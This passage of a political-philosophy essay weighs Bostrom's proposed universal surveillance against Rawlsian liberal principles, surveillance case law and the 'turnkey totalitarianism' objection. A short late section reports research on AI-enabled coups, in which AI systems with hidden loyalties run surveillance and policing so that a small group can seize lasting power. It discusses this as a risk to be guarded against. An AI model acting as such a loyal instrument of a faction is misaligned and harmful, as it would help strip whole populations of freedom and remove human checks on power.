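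- **Liberty and integrity of the person.** Rawls's examples of violations are slavery, serfdom and the denial of free movement and occupation. Someone wearing a tag can still travel and change jobs, so the case here is weaker. Still, the tag is compulsory, and Bostrom himself presents it as a successor to the ankle tags that some countries use instead of prison.
- **Rights of the rule of law.** Rawls's 1971 list includes freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure. A defender can say that a search which the law applies to everyone alike is not arbitrary. The liberal tradition has usually understood the protection differently, as requiring some ground for suspecting the particular person, and the Panopticon searches everybody without one.

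Surveillance damages thought, conscience and association mostly because people stop doing things when they know someone may be watching. A strict liberal could explain this damage much more easily if privacy were itself a basic liberty.

### Should privacy be on the list?

The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma argues in *Privacy Versus Security* (2007) that privacy should not have that kind of standing. He says people value privacy of information only as a means, whereas they value life and bodily integrity for their own sake. He does not care who knows that his hair is dirty blond, because nobody is likely to use it against him, but he does care who knows his genetic risk of disease, because an employer might refuse to hire him. Himma notes that earlier defenders of privacy also valued it for what it makes possible, such as intimacy for Charles Fried and control over social relationships for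 James Rachels. He concludes that security matters more than privacy, and adds that nothing in Rawls's two principles necessarily protects privacy.

Rawls gives another reason to leave privacy off the list of basic liberties. He wants a short list because each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential liberties and bringing back the unguided balancing that priority was meant to avoid. "Privacy" covers tax returns, bedroom conversations and the contents of a diary. If all of these had priority over the public good, a state could hardly collect taxes or trace an epidemic.

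But Himma's point about means and ends does not settle the matter, because he accepts that a right to property can be fundamental even though property is not valuable for its own sake. Rawls, too, calls the liberty of the person and the rule of law "supporting" liberties, which are on the list because people need them to secure their freedom of thought and conscience. He measures a liberty's significance partly by whether it is a necessary institutional means of protecting the exercise of the moral powers, and privacy could qualify in the same way.

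The political theorist Robert Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, provides premises for such an argument but doesn't apply them to surveillance. He holds that people have a highest-order interest in rationality, meaning the ability to form and revise their own plan of life, and that the basic liberties take priority because this interest does. Freedom of the person, personal property and immunity from arbitrary arrest and seizure serve the interest indirectly, by creating "stable and safe personal spaces" in which people can reflect and talk. If a home deserves protection from seizure for this reason, it seems to deserve some protection from cameras too.

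But Taylor's account also limits how much protection privacy would get. He thinks the state may not trade away free discussion of any topic, because no compensation can repair a discussion whose scope someone else has fixed. Above a basic minimum, however, he lets legislators who know their society make trades among the indirect liberties. A state might save money by slightly weakening criminal procedure, accept a small rise in arbitrary arrests and make up for it with larger media subsidies, provided that the arrests had nothing to do with what people discussed. On these terms, governments would have to protect a basic minimum of privacy but could trade away a good deal beyond it. They could search bags at airports, but the Panopticon would violate the minimum because it leaves no place where a person can think on paper unobserved.

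Another route is to change the test for which liberties count as basic. *What Are Basic Liberties?* argues that Rawls's definition, which refers only to the two moral powers, leaves out some freedoms that he rightly treated as basic. It proposes widening the definition by appeal to the liberal principle of legitimacy, Rawls's idea that state power must be justifiable to the citizens who live under it. Privacy plausibly counts as basic under such a test, because citizens can hardly hold officials to account if those officials know everything about them. Rawls mentions the risk that a broader test will admit many more liberties and weaken them all.

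The strict liberal does not need to show that privacy is a basic liberty, because the fuller a system of monitoring is, the more it interferes with thought, conscience and association, which are already on the list of basic liberties. The status of privacy matters more for partial systems, such as street cameras or a register of phone calls, whose effect on the listed liberties is harder to establish. If privacy is not basic in those cases, ordinary public safety reasons could be enough to justify monitoring, although *Privacy as Liberty and Security* (2023) still places the burden of justification on those who do the watching.

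### Does it matter that the system punishes only mass murder?

Defenders of surveillance can reply that it takes no liberty away. Nobody has a right to destroy a city, and a tag that leads to arrest only for preparing to do so leaves people free to worship, publish and organize as they like. On this view, surveillance merely regulates the basic liberties, as rules of order regulate a debate. Rawls's wording gives the reply some support, since he says that regulation may adapt the liberties to "certain social conditions necessary for their enduring exercise", and the survival of society is presumably one of them.

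The urban theorist Jane Jacobs thought that the eyes of strangers on a busy street helped people to live freely, because strangers might step in if something went wrong but otherwise did not judge. William Simon, writing in the *Boston Review*, thinks electronic surveillance can offer much the same combination. People watched by a computer that ignored everything except bomb-making would face even less judgment than they do from strangers on the street.

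Rawls lists three conditions that regulations of political speech must meet, and the Panopticon does badly on the first two. First, regulations may not restrict content or favor one doctrine over another. The law requiring the tag favors no doctrine, but software that looks for signs of an attack will have to treat some reading material and some associates as more suspicious than others. Second, regulations may not place an undue burden on any group, and people with unpopular opinions have far more to fear from being recorded than people with conventional ones. The milder version makes this inequality explicit, because only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

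The third condition is more favorable to the defender. A regulation becomes unreasonable once a considerably less restrictive and equally effective alternative is known and available. Rawls does not require the least restrictive measure imaginable, because nobody could identify it. The Panopticon meets this condition if Bostrom is right that nothing milder gives general protection, but not if targeted controls on laboratories would work as well.

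The strongest objection to the reply is that Rawls judges whether a liberty is intact by its "effective scope". For example, he rejects an unlimited right to use public places for speeches because, if everyone had it, people would in practice be able to say less. By the same measure, a system that forbade nothing but made people afraid to join a radical party would reduce their freedom of association. Simon reports another worry from the legal scholar Daniel Solove, that surveillance limited to detecting crime will sometimes lead to mistaken conclusions and harm innocent people. Simon considers Solove's broader argument a slippery slope, but people who know that mistakes happen have a reason to avoid looking suspicious even if there is no slippery slope.

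Whether monitoring is regulation or restriction therefore depends on how people behave under it. Sensors that could detect only enriched uranium would probably not change what anyone says, so they would count as regulation. A microphone around every neck would almost certainly count as restriction, because people would change what they say even if they were promised that most of it would be ignored.

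### Why Rawls rejected a world state

Bostrom's proposal also requires an authority that can deal with states that refuse to watch their citizens. Rawls opposed world government in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Following Immanuel Kant, he expected it to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples fought for their freedom. He preferred a society of self-governing peoples that cooperate through treaties and shared organizations.

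Rawls used "world government" to mean a single regime with the powers that central governments normally have. Bostrom's proposed authority would have narrower powers, since it would act only where failure could devastate civilization. An inspectorate for nuclear weapons might fit within Rawls's society of peoples, but a body that could order every country to monitor its population would be much harder to fit in. Policing is one of the central powers of a state, and such a body would be overruling the constitutions of free peoples.

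Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Rawls used Kant as a "theoretical short-cut" to avoid discussing whether a world federation is desirable. On her reading, Kant wanted a voluntary league of states as a first step and kept a world federation with coercive powers as the ideal, but he ruled out forcing states to join. Individuals in a state of nature have no laws, so even a bad state is an improvement for them. States already have laws, and the strongest power might destroy free institutions in the countries it absorbed. Kleingeld thinks Kant's deeper reason was that citizens who govern themselves have a right to decide whether to join, even if the federation would be better for them.

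If she is right, Kant has no objection in principle to a federation that states enter freely. He does object to Bostrom's other possibility, a single superpower that imposes stabilization on everyone else.

Rawls's fear that a world government would be despotic is a prediction, and scholars disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had a similar fear. He thought that a world government without a cohesive world society behind it would have to rule by authoritarian means. Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology was making states as vulnerable as individuals in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, which gives states the same reason to accept a common power. He has since proposed a republican federation in which states restrain one another without a ruler above them. Such a federation would avoid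 despotism, but it is less clear that it could compel a reluctant member in time.

An analysis published by Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, estimates that a democratic world state would be about as likely to stay democratic as the average country that has been a democracy at some point since 1900. This is only moderately reassuring, because many of those countries lost their democracy, and some regained it because other states defeated the regime or gave refuge to its opponents. If a world state lost its democracy, there would be no other states to help restore it. Bostrom accepts the point and warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress".

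### If the alternative is everyone's death

Critics found the priority of liberty too rigid long before anyone applied it to the VWH. Taylor quotes Brian Barry, who called it "outlandishly extreme", and Hart, who thought Rawls's argument for it dogmatic. The VWH provides an extreme case. Suppose that a devastating bomb is easy to make and only universal surveillance can stop people from using it. If a government refuses to use surveillance out of respect for liberty, its citizens will soon be dead, so the rule appears to defeat its own purpose.

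Himma gives a version of this argument from inside Rawls's theory. He considers a law that lets the state secretly obtain library records to fight terrorism. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know how many lives the law would save, so they compare the worst outcomes, as Rawls says they should when they know so little. They would choose the law because its worst outcome, in which it changes the reading habits of millions and saves nobody, is better than the worst outcome without it, which is a great many deaths. Presumably they would have even more reason to choose it if the deaths included everyone.

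Himma doubts that Rawls meant people to test single laws in this way, and in the lecture Rawls leaves legislation to a later stage, when legislators know the facts. Himma also thinks such a law is not justified given what is known about terrorists, who are unlikely to leave so obvious a trail. He underestimates the worst that surveillance could do. If it could lead to a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, we are comparing two catastrophes, and the choice is no longer easy.

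A strict liberal would do better to answer that the priority of liberty never applied in the imagined case, because it holds only under reasonably favorable conditions. Taylor thinks these include whatever people need to form a plan of life in a meaningful way, which he observes would be difficult under a continual threat of violent death. He says that insisting on the basic liberties would "fetishize" them when setting them aside for a time is the best way to secure the interest they serve. He discusses the threshold for these conditions in terms of wealth, but a society under constant nuclear attack from its own members would surely also fall below it.

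Rawls also allowed exceptions to strict rules. In *The Law of Peoples* he accepted that Britain, while it stood alone against Nazi Germany, could set aside the ban on attacking civilians, because a German victory would have been an immeasurable evil and Britain had no other means of resisting. He did not extend the exception to the later bombing of Dresden or Hiroshima. Someone who reasons this way would set aside a principle to save humanity, but would first want evidence of an actual threat.

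This answer saves the strict liberal from absurdity, but it requires accepting some additional chance of disaster in return for not living under a system that may never be needed. The exception begins when the catastrophe is at hand, and if Bostrom is right about timing, that may be too late to start building the system. Rawls's example of unilateral disarmament suggests that he would let a free people take such a chance, though this is harder to justify when foreigners share the risk.

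## The case that liberals may accept it to protect liberty

A strict liberal sets aside the priority of liberty only when catastrophe is imminent. Other liberals believe their own premises allow strong preventive measures much earlier. They can argue that preventing a catastrophe protects liberty, because the catastrophe would end every liberty. They can also argue that a grave enough threat removes the favorable conditions that priority depends on, or that survival is a basic need and comes before the first principle. The philosophers who developed these ideas were mostly writing about voting, climate policy and human extinction. A defender of preventive surveillance therefore has to extend their arguments, and some of them do not apply well to surveillance.

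### Restricting liberty for the sake of liberty

Rawls lets a state restrict a basic liberty to prevent a greater loss to the basic liberties. Extinction would be the greatest loss possible, so a government that acts to prevent it seems to be protecting liberty rather than trading it for security. Porter and Gibbons quote a test from *A Theory of Justice* for giving some people less liberty than others. The people with less must benefit, and they must be willing to accept the loss for "the greater protection of their other liberties".

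House searches during an attempted coup might pass this test. Universal monitoring would pass less easily, because the loss to thought, conscience and association is nearly certain and affects everyone, while the gain is only a lower probability of losing everything. Rawls compared risks to liberty in his remarks on strict-liability laws, but he offered no scale for doing so. The argument is convincing if extinction is likely and the restriction is mild. It is weaker if the threat is devastation as Bostrom defines it, which need not end liberty everywhere.

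### When conditions stop being favorable

Rawls allowed societies that cannot yet establish the basic liberties to follow a more general conception of justice, which gives liberty no special priority and permits inequalities of any kind if everyone benefits. A defender of surveillance could say that societies in a world with an easily made bomb are in this position.

The difficulty is deciding how much danger makes conditions unfavorable. Porter and Gibbons note that existential risk is universal and permanent, so if any such risk made conditions unfavorable, they would never be favorable, and Rawls's theory would apply to no actual country. Rawls could not accept that, since he judged conditions favorable despite nuclear weapons.

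A more plausible line would depend on whether courts, elections and ordinary planning still work. In Bostrom's story of the blogger, they would all be working on the morning the post appeared but might not be a month later. This line would permit a government to use a surveillance system once the attacks had begun, but not to build one years earlier. A defender of preventive surveillance could answer that each generation has a duty to preserve just institutions as well as to enjoy them. That is a good answer, but it relies again on the argument that the state is restricting liberty to protect liberty, which depends on uncertain probabilities.

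### Survival as a basic need

Existential risk threatens people's lives and basic needs, so Porter and Gibbons bring it under the principle of basic needs, which Rawls was willing to place before the first principle. This looks like the strongest of the three arguments, because whatever comes before the first principle does not have to be weighed against liberty.

Read literally, though, the prior principle would justify too much. No government can reduce the risk of death to zero, so if survival had absolute priority, any measure that lowered the risk by even one in a billion would override freedom of speech, and the state would never get to apply the first principle. The prior principle must instead require adequate security, just as a country with enough food has met the need for food even though a famine is possible. Somebody then has to decide how much security is adequate, and it is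 hard to see how they could do that without considering what people would have to give up for more of it.

The principle is also meant to let people use their liberties. Air filters and vaccine stockpiles serve that purpose, but a system that kept people alive and left them afraid to worship or organize would not serve it very well. Still, a strict liberal who puts protection from mass death in the same class as economic growth owes some explanation, because people can have liberty without growth but not without staying alive.

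### Porter and Gibbons on democracy

Porter and Gibbons rely mainly on the argument from basic needs, which they use against equal political liberty, the equal right to vote and hold office. Rawls's parties do not know which generation they belong to, and they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls used this to argue that each generation should save enough to maintain just institutions for the next. Porter and Gibbons argue that such saving is pointless if nobody is left to inherit the institutions, so the parties would also want earlier generations to have limited existential risk.

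The parties would care about existential catastrophe even if they thought only of their own generation. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of one over the next century is about 1 in 6. If that estimate is ten times too high, the chance is still about 1 in 60, and few people would want principles that made the risk harder to reduce.

They then ask whether democracies are good at reducing it. Most existential risks are remote, individually unlikely and hard to understand, and Porter and Gibbons find three weaknesses in the way democracies handle problems of this kind:

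- **Ignorance.** Learning about politics takes time, and one vote almost never changes the result, so most voters reasonably don't bother.
- **Irrationality.** A voter pays almost nothing for holding a false political belief, but may lose friends by giving up one that the group shares.
- **Short-termism.** Politicians who want to be reelected favor visible benefits now and leave the costs to people who cannot yet vote. Many also depend on donors who want quick results.

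Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know a better system. They compare the parties to a gambler who has to bet on several races and sees one horse limping past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse shape, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race. They therefore recommend "political experimentalism", under which justice would permit societies to try some non-democratic systems and compare the results. Candidates include epistocracy, which gives better-informed citizens more political power, and lottocracy, which picks legislators at random.

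Defenders of democracy can appeal to the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if each of 1,001 independent voters has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters do better than chance on such questions, and if each voter's chance is only 45 percent, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. They also consider reforms, such as an ombudsman for future generations or extra weight for young people's votes. They suspect that these reforms would shift decisions toward the long term without making them any better informed, and they note that weighting votes by age already violates political equality.

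They have more difficulty with the historical record, because existing democracies are richer and less prone to famine than existing autocracies. Porter and Gibbons answer that nobody has tried most liberal alternatives to democracy, and that many scholars credit the peace and prosperity of democracies to their liberal institutions rather than to elections. That answer may help their case against equal voting, but it makes the case harder to extend to surveillance, which endangers those same liberal institutions.

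Barnes and Buhl (2021), two research interns, take a more favorable view of democracy in their tentative analysis, *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*. They suggest that the long-term future is best served by voters who are as competent as possible and by fairly high levels of the other features of liberal democracy, between 5 and 9 out of 10. They think most of these features help prevent authoritarianism, but concede that strong liberal protections could also help dangerous information spread, which is the part of the problem that worries Bostrom.

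Rawls's own main argument for equal political liberty concerns self-respect. According to Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, Rawls thinks people need a secure sense of self-respect to develop and use the two moral powers, and need equal political liberty to be secure in it. Porter and Gibbons leave a full answer to this argument for elsewhere, which is one reason their conclusion is tentative. But they deny that unequal votes must be an insult, since Rawls bases equality on everyone having the moral powers to a minimum degree, and he accepts judicial review, which gives judges a power that other citizens lack. The comparison with judges is not very reassuring, because an epistocracy might take votes from people for failing a test, whereas citizens who are not judges have not failed anything.

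Self-respect is less of an obstacle to universal surveillance than to Bostrom's milder version, in which only people on a list wear tags, because a system that watches everyone ranks nobody below anyone else.

### Why their argument stops short of surveillance

Porter and Gibbons give up only equal political liberty. Their alternative systems must still meet all of Rawls's other requirements, including liberty of conscience. But they allow that if other requirements of justice also made existential risk harder to reduce, the parties might have reason to reject those too. A defender of surveillance could try to apply the same argument to freedom from general searches instead of the vote.

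The substitution fails for two reasons. First, Porter and Gibbons rely on Rawls's remark that equal political liberty is "subordinate to the other freedoms", so giving it up to protect them trades a less important freedom for more important ones. Surveillance would damage several of those more important freedoms. Second, their case for experiments assumes that societies can compare systems and abandon the bad ones. One country could try lottocracy for ten years while its neighbors watched, but a surveillance system that has to cover almost the whole world to work leaves no neighbors for comparison and may be hard to switch off.

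They also count permanent universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so parties who want to minimize existential risk would have to ask whether a surveillance system prevents more of that risk than it creates. Estimates of the risk of permanent tyranny are rough, but the parties could not treat it as zero.

### Counting the freedom of future people

A liberal can also count the liberty of future people directly. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, defends "long-term liberalism", which makes freedom a central goal of institutions and often gives special weight to its distribution in the distant future. He measures freedom by the options people can actually take, adjusted for their value, and counts gains for more when they go to people with little freedom. He gives freedom great weight but not Rawls's absolute priority.

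Schmidt cites an estimate of 10^14 future people, more than ten thousand for each person alive today, and asks whether their freedom would justify almost any restriction on ours. He thinks it is unlikely to do so in practice, because what is good for freedom in the long run is usually good for it now. Institutions tend to persist, unfree institutions tend to strengthen themselves, and a dictator with advanced AI might make his rule permanent. Schmidt therefore expects that the best way to secure future freedom is to protect present freedom rather than take "an autocratic detour".

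Schmidt makes a similar claim about catastrophic risk. If someone plans to play Russian roulette with a sleeping partner this year, the partner is already less free, even if the chamber turns out to be empty, because she is less likely to live to use her options. On this view, people in a vulnerable world are less free than they think, and reducing the danger makes them freer now. The measures Schmidt has in mind include arms control and pandemic prevention, which restrict ordinary people very little. Universal monitoring may well be an exception to his claim that reducing the danger makes people freer.

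His theory can support either side. Extinction would leave no options, and a tag that stopped only mass murder would remove hardly any option worth having. But if a later ruler might misuse the tags, people are less likely to be able to use their options, for the same reason as in the case of the sleeping partner.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose surveillance lowers the probability of extinction by *a* and raises the probability of permanent tyranny by *b*. Let *V* be the total freedom in a free future and *T* the total under tyranny, with extinction counting as zero. Surveillance then increases expected freedom when

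*a* × *V* > *b* × (*V* − *T*).

If people under a permanent tyranny would have almost no freedom, this reduces to *a* > *b*. The burden on people alive today then barely affects the calculation, which depends on whether the system would lower the risk of extinction by more than it would raise the risk of tyranny, and nobody knows whether it would.

The model also assumes that a future without people is bad because it contains no freedom. Schmidt distinguishes this reason to promote freedom from a duty to respect persons. He assumes that respect gives no reason to create free people but does give a reason not to leave people with too little freedom. A liberal who cares mainly about respect would therefore worry more about a lasting tyranny than about an empty future, although extinction would still be a terrible wrong to the people it killed. Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral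 inequality and the long-term future* that distant future people already have some rights as "expected persons". If he is right, even a strict liberal has to consider what present generations build for them.

Schmidt also thinks that uncertainty favors choices that later generations can reverse. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) observe in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that functioning institutions tend to reproduce themselves, so a temporary system may become permanent unless its designers plan for its end.

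### The conditions a liberal would impose, and what judges have accepted

Liberals who accept surveillance to protect liberty would, for the same reason, have to insist on at least five conditions: necessity, least restriction, equal application, expiry and accountability. Judges have applied similar conditions to surveillance laws. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), German lawyers challenged a law that allowed the authorities to secretly open mail and listen to telephone calls. The European Court of Human Rights found that the law did not violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence.

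| Condition | Why a liberal would impose it | The German law in *Klass* |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Liberty may give way only to prevent a greater loss of liberty. | Officials needed facts suggesting that someone was planning or had committed certain serious crimes. |
| Least restriction | Anything beyond what the danger requires is a loss of liberty for nothing. | Other methods had to be hopeless or considerably harder, and officials could monitor only suspects and their presumed contacts. |
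| Equal application | One group may not buy its safety with another group's liberty. | The law could apply to anyone who used the mail or a telephone. |
| Expiry | The justification ends when the danger does. | An order lasted at most three months, and officials had to apply again to renew it. |
| Accountability | Without it, officials could ignore the other conditions. | A parliamentary board that included the opposition received regular reports, and an independent commission could end any measure. |

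In one passage the Court came close to Rawls's position. It associated secret surveillance with the police state and held that such powers are tolerable only as far as they are "strictly necessary for safeguarding the democratic institutions". It also warned that a state could destroy democracy while claiming to defend it. But Article 8 permits interference for other purposes, including a country's economic well-being, a ground Rawls would not have allowed. The Court also spoke of balancing the individual's right against the needs of society.

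One safeguard the Court cited in the German law was that it did not permit general or exploratory surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much communication the American and British agencies were collecting, the Court had to consider programs that begin without any suspect. It ruled on the British program in *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). According to the barrister Julian Milford (2021), the main holding was that bulk interception may in principle be compatible with the Convention, and that states have wide discretion over the type of system they need but less over its safeguards. The Court set out eight criteria for those safeguards, which must apply at every stage because the intrusion grows as a program moves from collecting messages to having an analyst read them.

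According to the Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges unanimously found that the United Kingdom's bulk interception had violated Article 8. One of the main defects was that nobody independent of the government had authorized it. A government could correct that defect and continue to intercept on the same scale, so the ruling advanced accountability more than least restriction.

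Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, argue that the Court conceded too much. They think judges should check in turn whether a measure leaves the essence of the right intact, has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is the least intrusive way to achieve that aim, and brings benefits in proportion to the harm. They argue that in mass surveillance cases the Court has stopped doing this and mainly examines procedure, which turns national security into an exception to the right. This matters for the Panopticon because a court that examined only procedure might accept a system that recorded everyone, provided it had warrants, inspectors and audits.

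Duroy and Scheinin find some hope in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case about a law that required messaging services to store users' communications and help the security services decrypt them. They read the judgment as recognizing a core of privacy that no security argument can override. Bostrom's freedom tag would probably invade any such core, since it records whatever is on the wearer's screen. But they fear that *Podchasov* may remain an isolated judgment against Russia, because the Court tends to defer more to Western European governments.

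In 2026 the Court continued to find fault with badly supervised powers. In February, in *Case of Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), it ruled against Hungary for ordering secret "integrity testing" of state employees indiscriminately and without adequate safeguards. Later that month it ruled against a Bulgarian law that let the secret services place undercover agents in organizations. Vassileva (2026), in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, reports that the decision was unanimous and that the law lacked effective guarantees against arbitrary use. In April, in *Case of Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), the Court ruled against a security agency that had refused to disclose whether it had gathered information.

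The Court has also applied *Big Brother Watch* to people outside the United Kingdom, as Privacy International describes in *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders*. That supports applying the law equally across borders, which a global system would need. As of June 2026, however, Duroy and Scheinin knew of only one judgment on facial recognition and none on software that analyzes video of people's behavior, the technology closest to the Panopticon.

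### Would a system on standby meet the conditions?

A defender of Bostrom's standby system might say that it restricts nobody until it is switched on. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Klass*. The German government said it had never monitored the applicants, but the Court held that the mere existence of the law interfered with everyone who might be subject to it, because the threat of surveillance discourages free communication. The comparison is inexact because Germans in 1978 could not tell whether anyone was listening, whereas a tag in a drawer is plainly not recording. Hidden sensors in buildings would be much more like the German wiretaps.

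Equal application is the easiest condition to satisfy, as long as ministers and freedom officers have to wear tags too. A standby system could be reasonably accountable while the government was building it, because a legislature could inspect it and judges could control who had the authority to turn it on. Accountability would be harder to maintain at activation, when the authorities would have little time and might have to keep the danger secret. A panel of judges with security clearance could review the evidence in secret, much as the German commission did. Whether the system is the least restrictive one available depends on how well narrower monitoring would work.

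Using the system today would fail both the necessity condition and Rawls's crisis test. Building it is a closer question, but the case for building it early depends on how likely a threat is to come with little warning, so necessity remains unproven.

The standby system fails the expiry condition. A law could limit each activation to three months, as the German law did with its orders. But the system would have no natural end date, because it exists to meet a danger that nobody can identify in advance, and nobody could certify that the urn holds no more black balls. Legislators could vote every few years on whether to keep it, but they would lack the same evidence each time. Duroy and Scheinin note that emergency security measures tend to become permanent because nobody wants to be blamed for the next attack.

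Dismantling the system after a fixed period would satisfy the expiry condition but leave the country unprepared, which Bostrom wanted to avoid. A liberal who accepts surveillance to protect liberty therefore has to give up either the standby system or the expiry condition. Giving up the expiry condition means relying on every future government to respect the limits the first one set.

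## The turnkey-totalitarianism objection and the replies to it

Many critics of surveillance think a free people should never rely on every future government to respect the limits the first one set. A government might build a surveillance system for limited use, and a later ruler could use it for total control without building anything new. This danger is called turnkey totalitarianism because the system, like a turnkey factory, would be handed over ready to run.

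### Where the phrase came from

William Binney, a mathematician who had helped automate the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) worldwide eavesdropping, used the phrase in a 2012 interview with *Wired* about a $2 billion data center the agency was building in Utah. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2012), a digital rights group, he held his thumb and forefinger close together and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state."

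Binney objected in part to where the agency had put its equipment. He said it could have tapped the undersea cables where they come ashore, which would have limited it to international communications, but it chose switching buildings around the country that also carry most domestic traffic. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it had neither the authority nor the equipment to collect such information inside the United States. The EFF disputed this with evidence from its lawsuits. If Binney was right, Americans were relying on a legal rule to protect domestic communications that the agency could have kept physically out of its reach.

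Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the NSA's secrets in 2013, said in an interview that Democracy Now! broadcast as *You're Being Watched* (2013) that only policy restrained the surveillance state. He argued that a new leader could therefore point to a crisis, "flip the switch" and leave the public with no means of resisting, which he called "turnkey tyranny".

The worry about turnkey totalitarianism is older than the phrase itself. Senator Frank Church, who led an investigation of the American intelligence agencies in 1975, warned that they could turn their technology on the American people, and that there would then be "no place to hide" (EFF). In another remark, he imagined a dictator using that technology to "impose total tyranny" (College of Wooster).

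Bostrom takes his version of the objection from Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Two writers, one of them a colleague of Sanchez's, had defended the NSA's collection of phone records, arguing in part that critics could not name a single abuse. Sanchez disputed that claim in the Cato Institute's *A Reply to Epstein & Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program*, but he thought it mattered more whether building such a system shifts the balance between state and citizen too far, even if nobody objects to its current use. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant and use lawfully for many years. The cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful a tool for later officials who acted from "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence" in their own judgment. Salon added the word "turnkey" in its headline when it reprinted the passage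 as *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013).

Only one of the three motives Sanchez describes requires a wicked official. An official who panics after an attack, or who is sure he knows best, may sincerely believe he is protecting the public, so keeping wicked people out of office would not be enough.

Sanchez's cameras closely resemble Bostrom's standby system, and Bostrom quotes the passage at length. He accepts that "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk", even if nobody intends to turn the key. He also accepts that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

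People who raise the objection may mean that someone will probably use the surveillance system to impose totalitarian rule eventually, or that people living under such a system are already unfree, whatever their rulers do with it. Much of Bostrom's reply addresses only the first claim.

### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

Small yearly risks add up when a system has no end date. A standby system with a 1 in 200 chance each year of falling into the wrong hands has about a 39 percent chance of doing so within a century. But most tyrannies end, and a system misused for ten years does less harm than one that nobody can ever take back.

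The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited, examines what it would take for a tyranny to last. In a passage he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the quick end of past totalitarian regimes was a lucky accident. He thinks their survival depends on succession, because each new generation of leaders has to believe in the system. A regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

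Bostrom's two remedies are uncomfortably close to these two dangers. A ruler with the High-tech Panopticon could watch every possible successor for signs of doubt, and a single authority over all states would leave those successors no freer country to learn from. Bostrom's global authority would have limited powers and leave national governments in place, so it need not be the world government Caplan feared. But if it required every state to monitor its population, it would create the first danger in every country at once.

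Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. In a post on Econlib (2008), he quotes his warning that exaggerated fears of doom could become the rationale for world government, and that unification may be a greater threat than the dangers it is meant to prevent. He admits the figure is a guess and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. His comparison also depends on his low estimate of the other dangers, since only nuclear war, of all the catastrophes in the volume, gave him pause. Someone who takes the VWH seriously could accept his 5 percent and still think unification the smaller risk.

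Caplan was also writing before AI could do much of the work of secret police. Until now a tyrant has needed thousands of people to listen, arrest and guard, and any of them might refuse, leak or defect. Sanchez describes a milder version of this check in Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014). Companies that had helped with surveillance outside legal procedures eventually began to insist on court orders. He thinks the programs would have continued without court orders for much longer if the agencies had not needed the companies' help. He concludes that there may be systems a state should not build even under the best imaginable rules.

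Bostrom's Panopticon still employs human officers, inspectors and police, all of whom could refuse an order. But software already selects the scenes an officer sees, and a government could have an obvious financial reason to automate more of the decisions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the broad cooperation that past coups have needed. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable models. A surveillance network run by such systems would obey the group that controlled them and help that group find anyone organizing against it.

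In a footnote, Bostrom considers a ruler who kills much of his own population. Today this would provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but those risks would not restrain him if a centralized AI police force could reliably suppress resistance and robots could replace workers. Bostrom adds that such a ruler would also have less reason to kill, because the police would keep him in power anyway and a rich automated economy could cheaply give everyone a high standard of living. The weaker motive is some reassurance about massacres, but nobody could remove such a regime.

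A lasting tyranny would still be hard to establish. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. No totalitarian state has come close. The organization nevertheless thinks there is some chance that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make this kind of stability achievable. An international surveillance system would make the first step easier, because a group that captured it would not have to conquer the countries the system already covered.

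### Unfree even if nobody turns the key

Political theorists in the republican tradition object to the system even if the chance of misuse is small. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. He gives the example of a slave whose kindly master may never give an unwelcome order. The slave still needs the master's permission for everything he does and has reason to stay on his good side. The legal scholar Andrew Roberts argues in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015) that people who obtain information about us can gain power over us, and that this makes us less free even if they never use that power.

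A standby system could put a whole population in the slave's position. This objection goes further than the ruling in *Klass*, which relied on the chilling effect of possible monitoring. A republican would object even if people forgot about the tags in their drawers and spoke as freely as ever.

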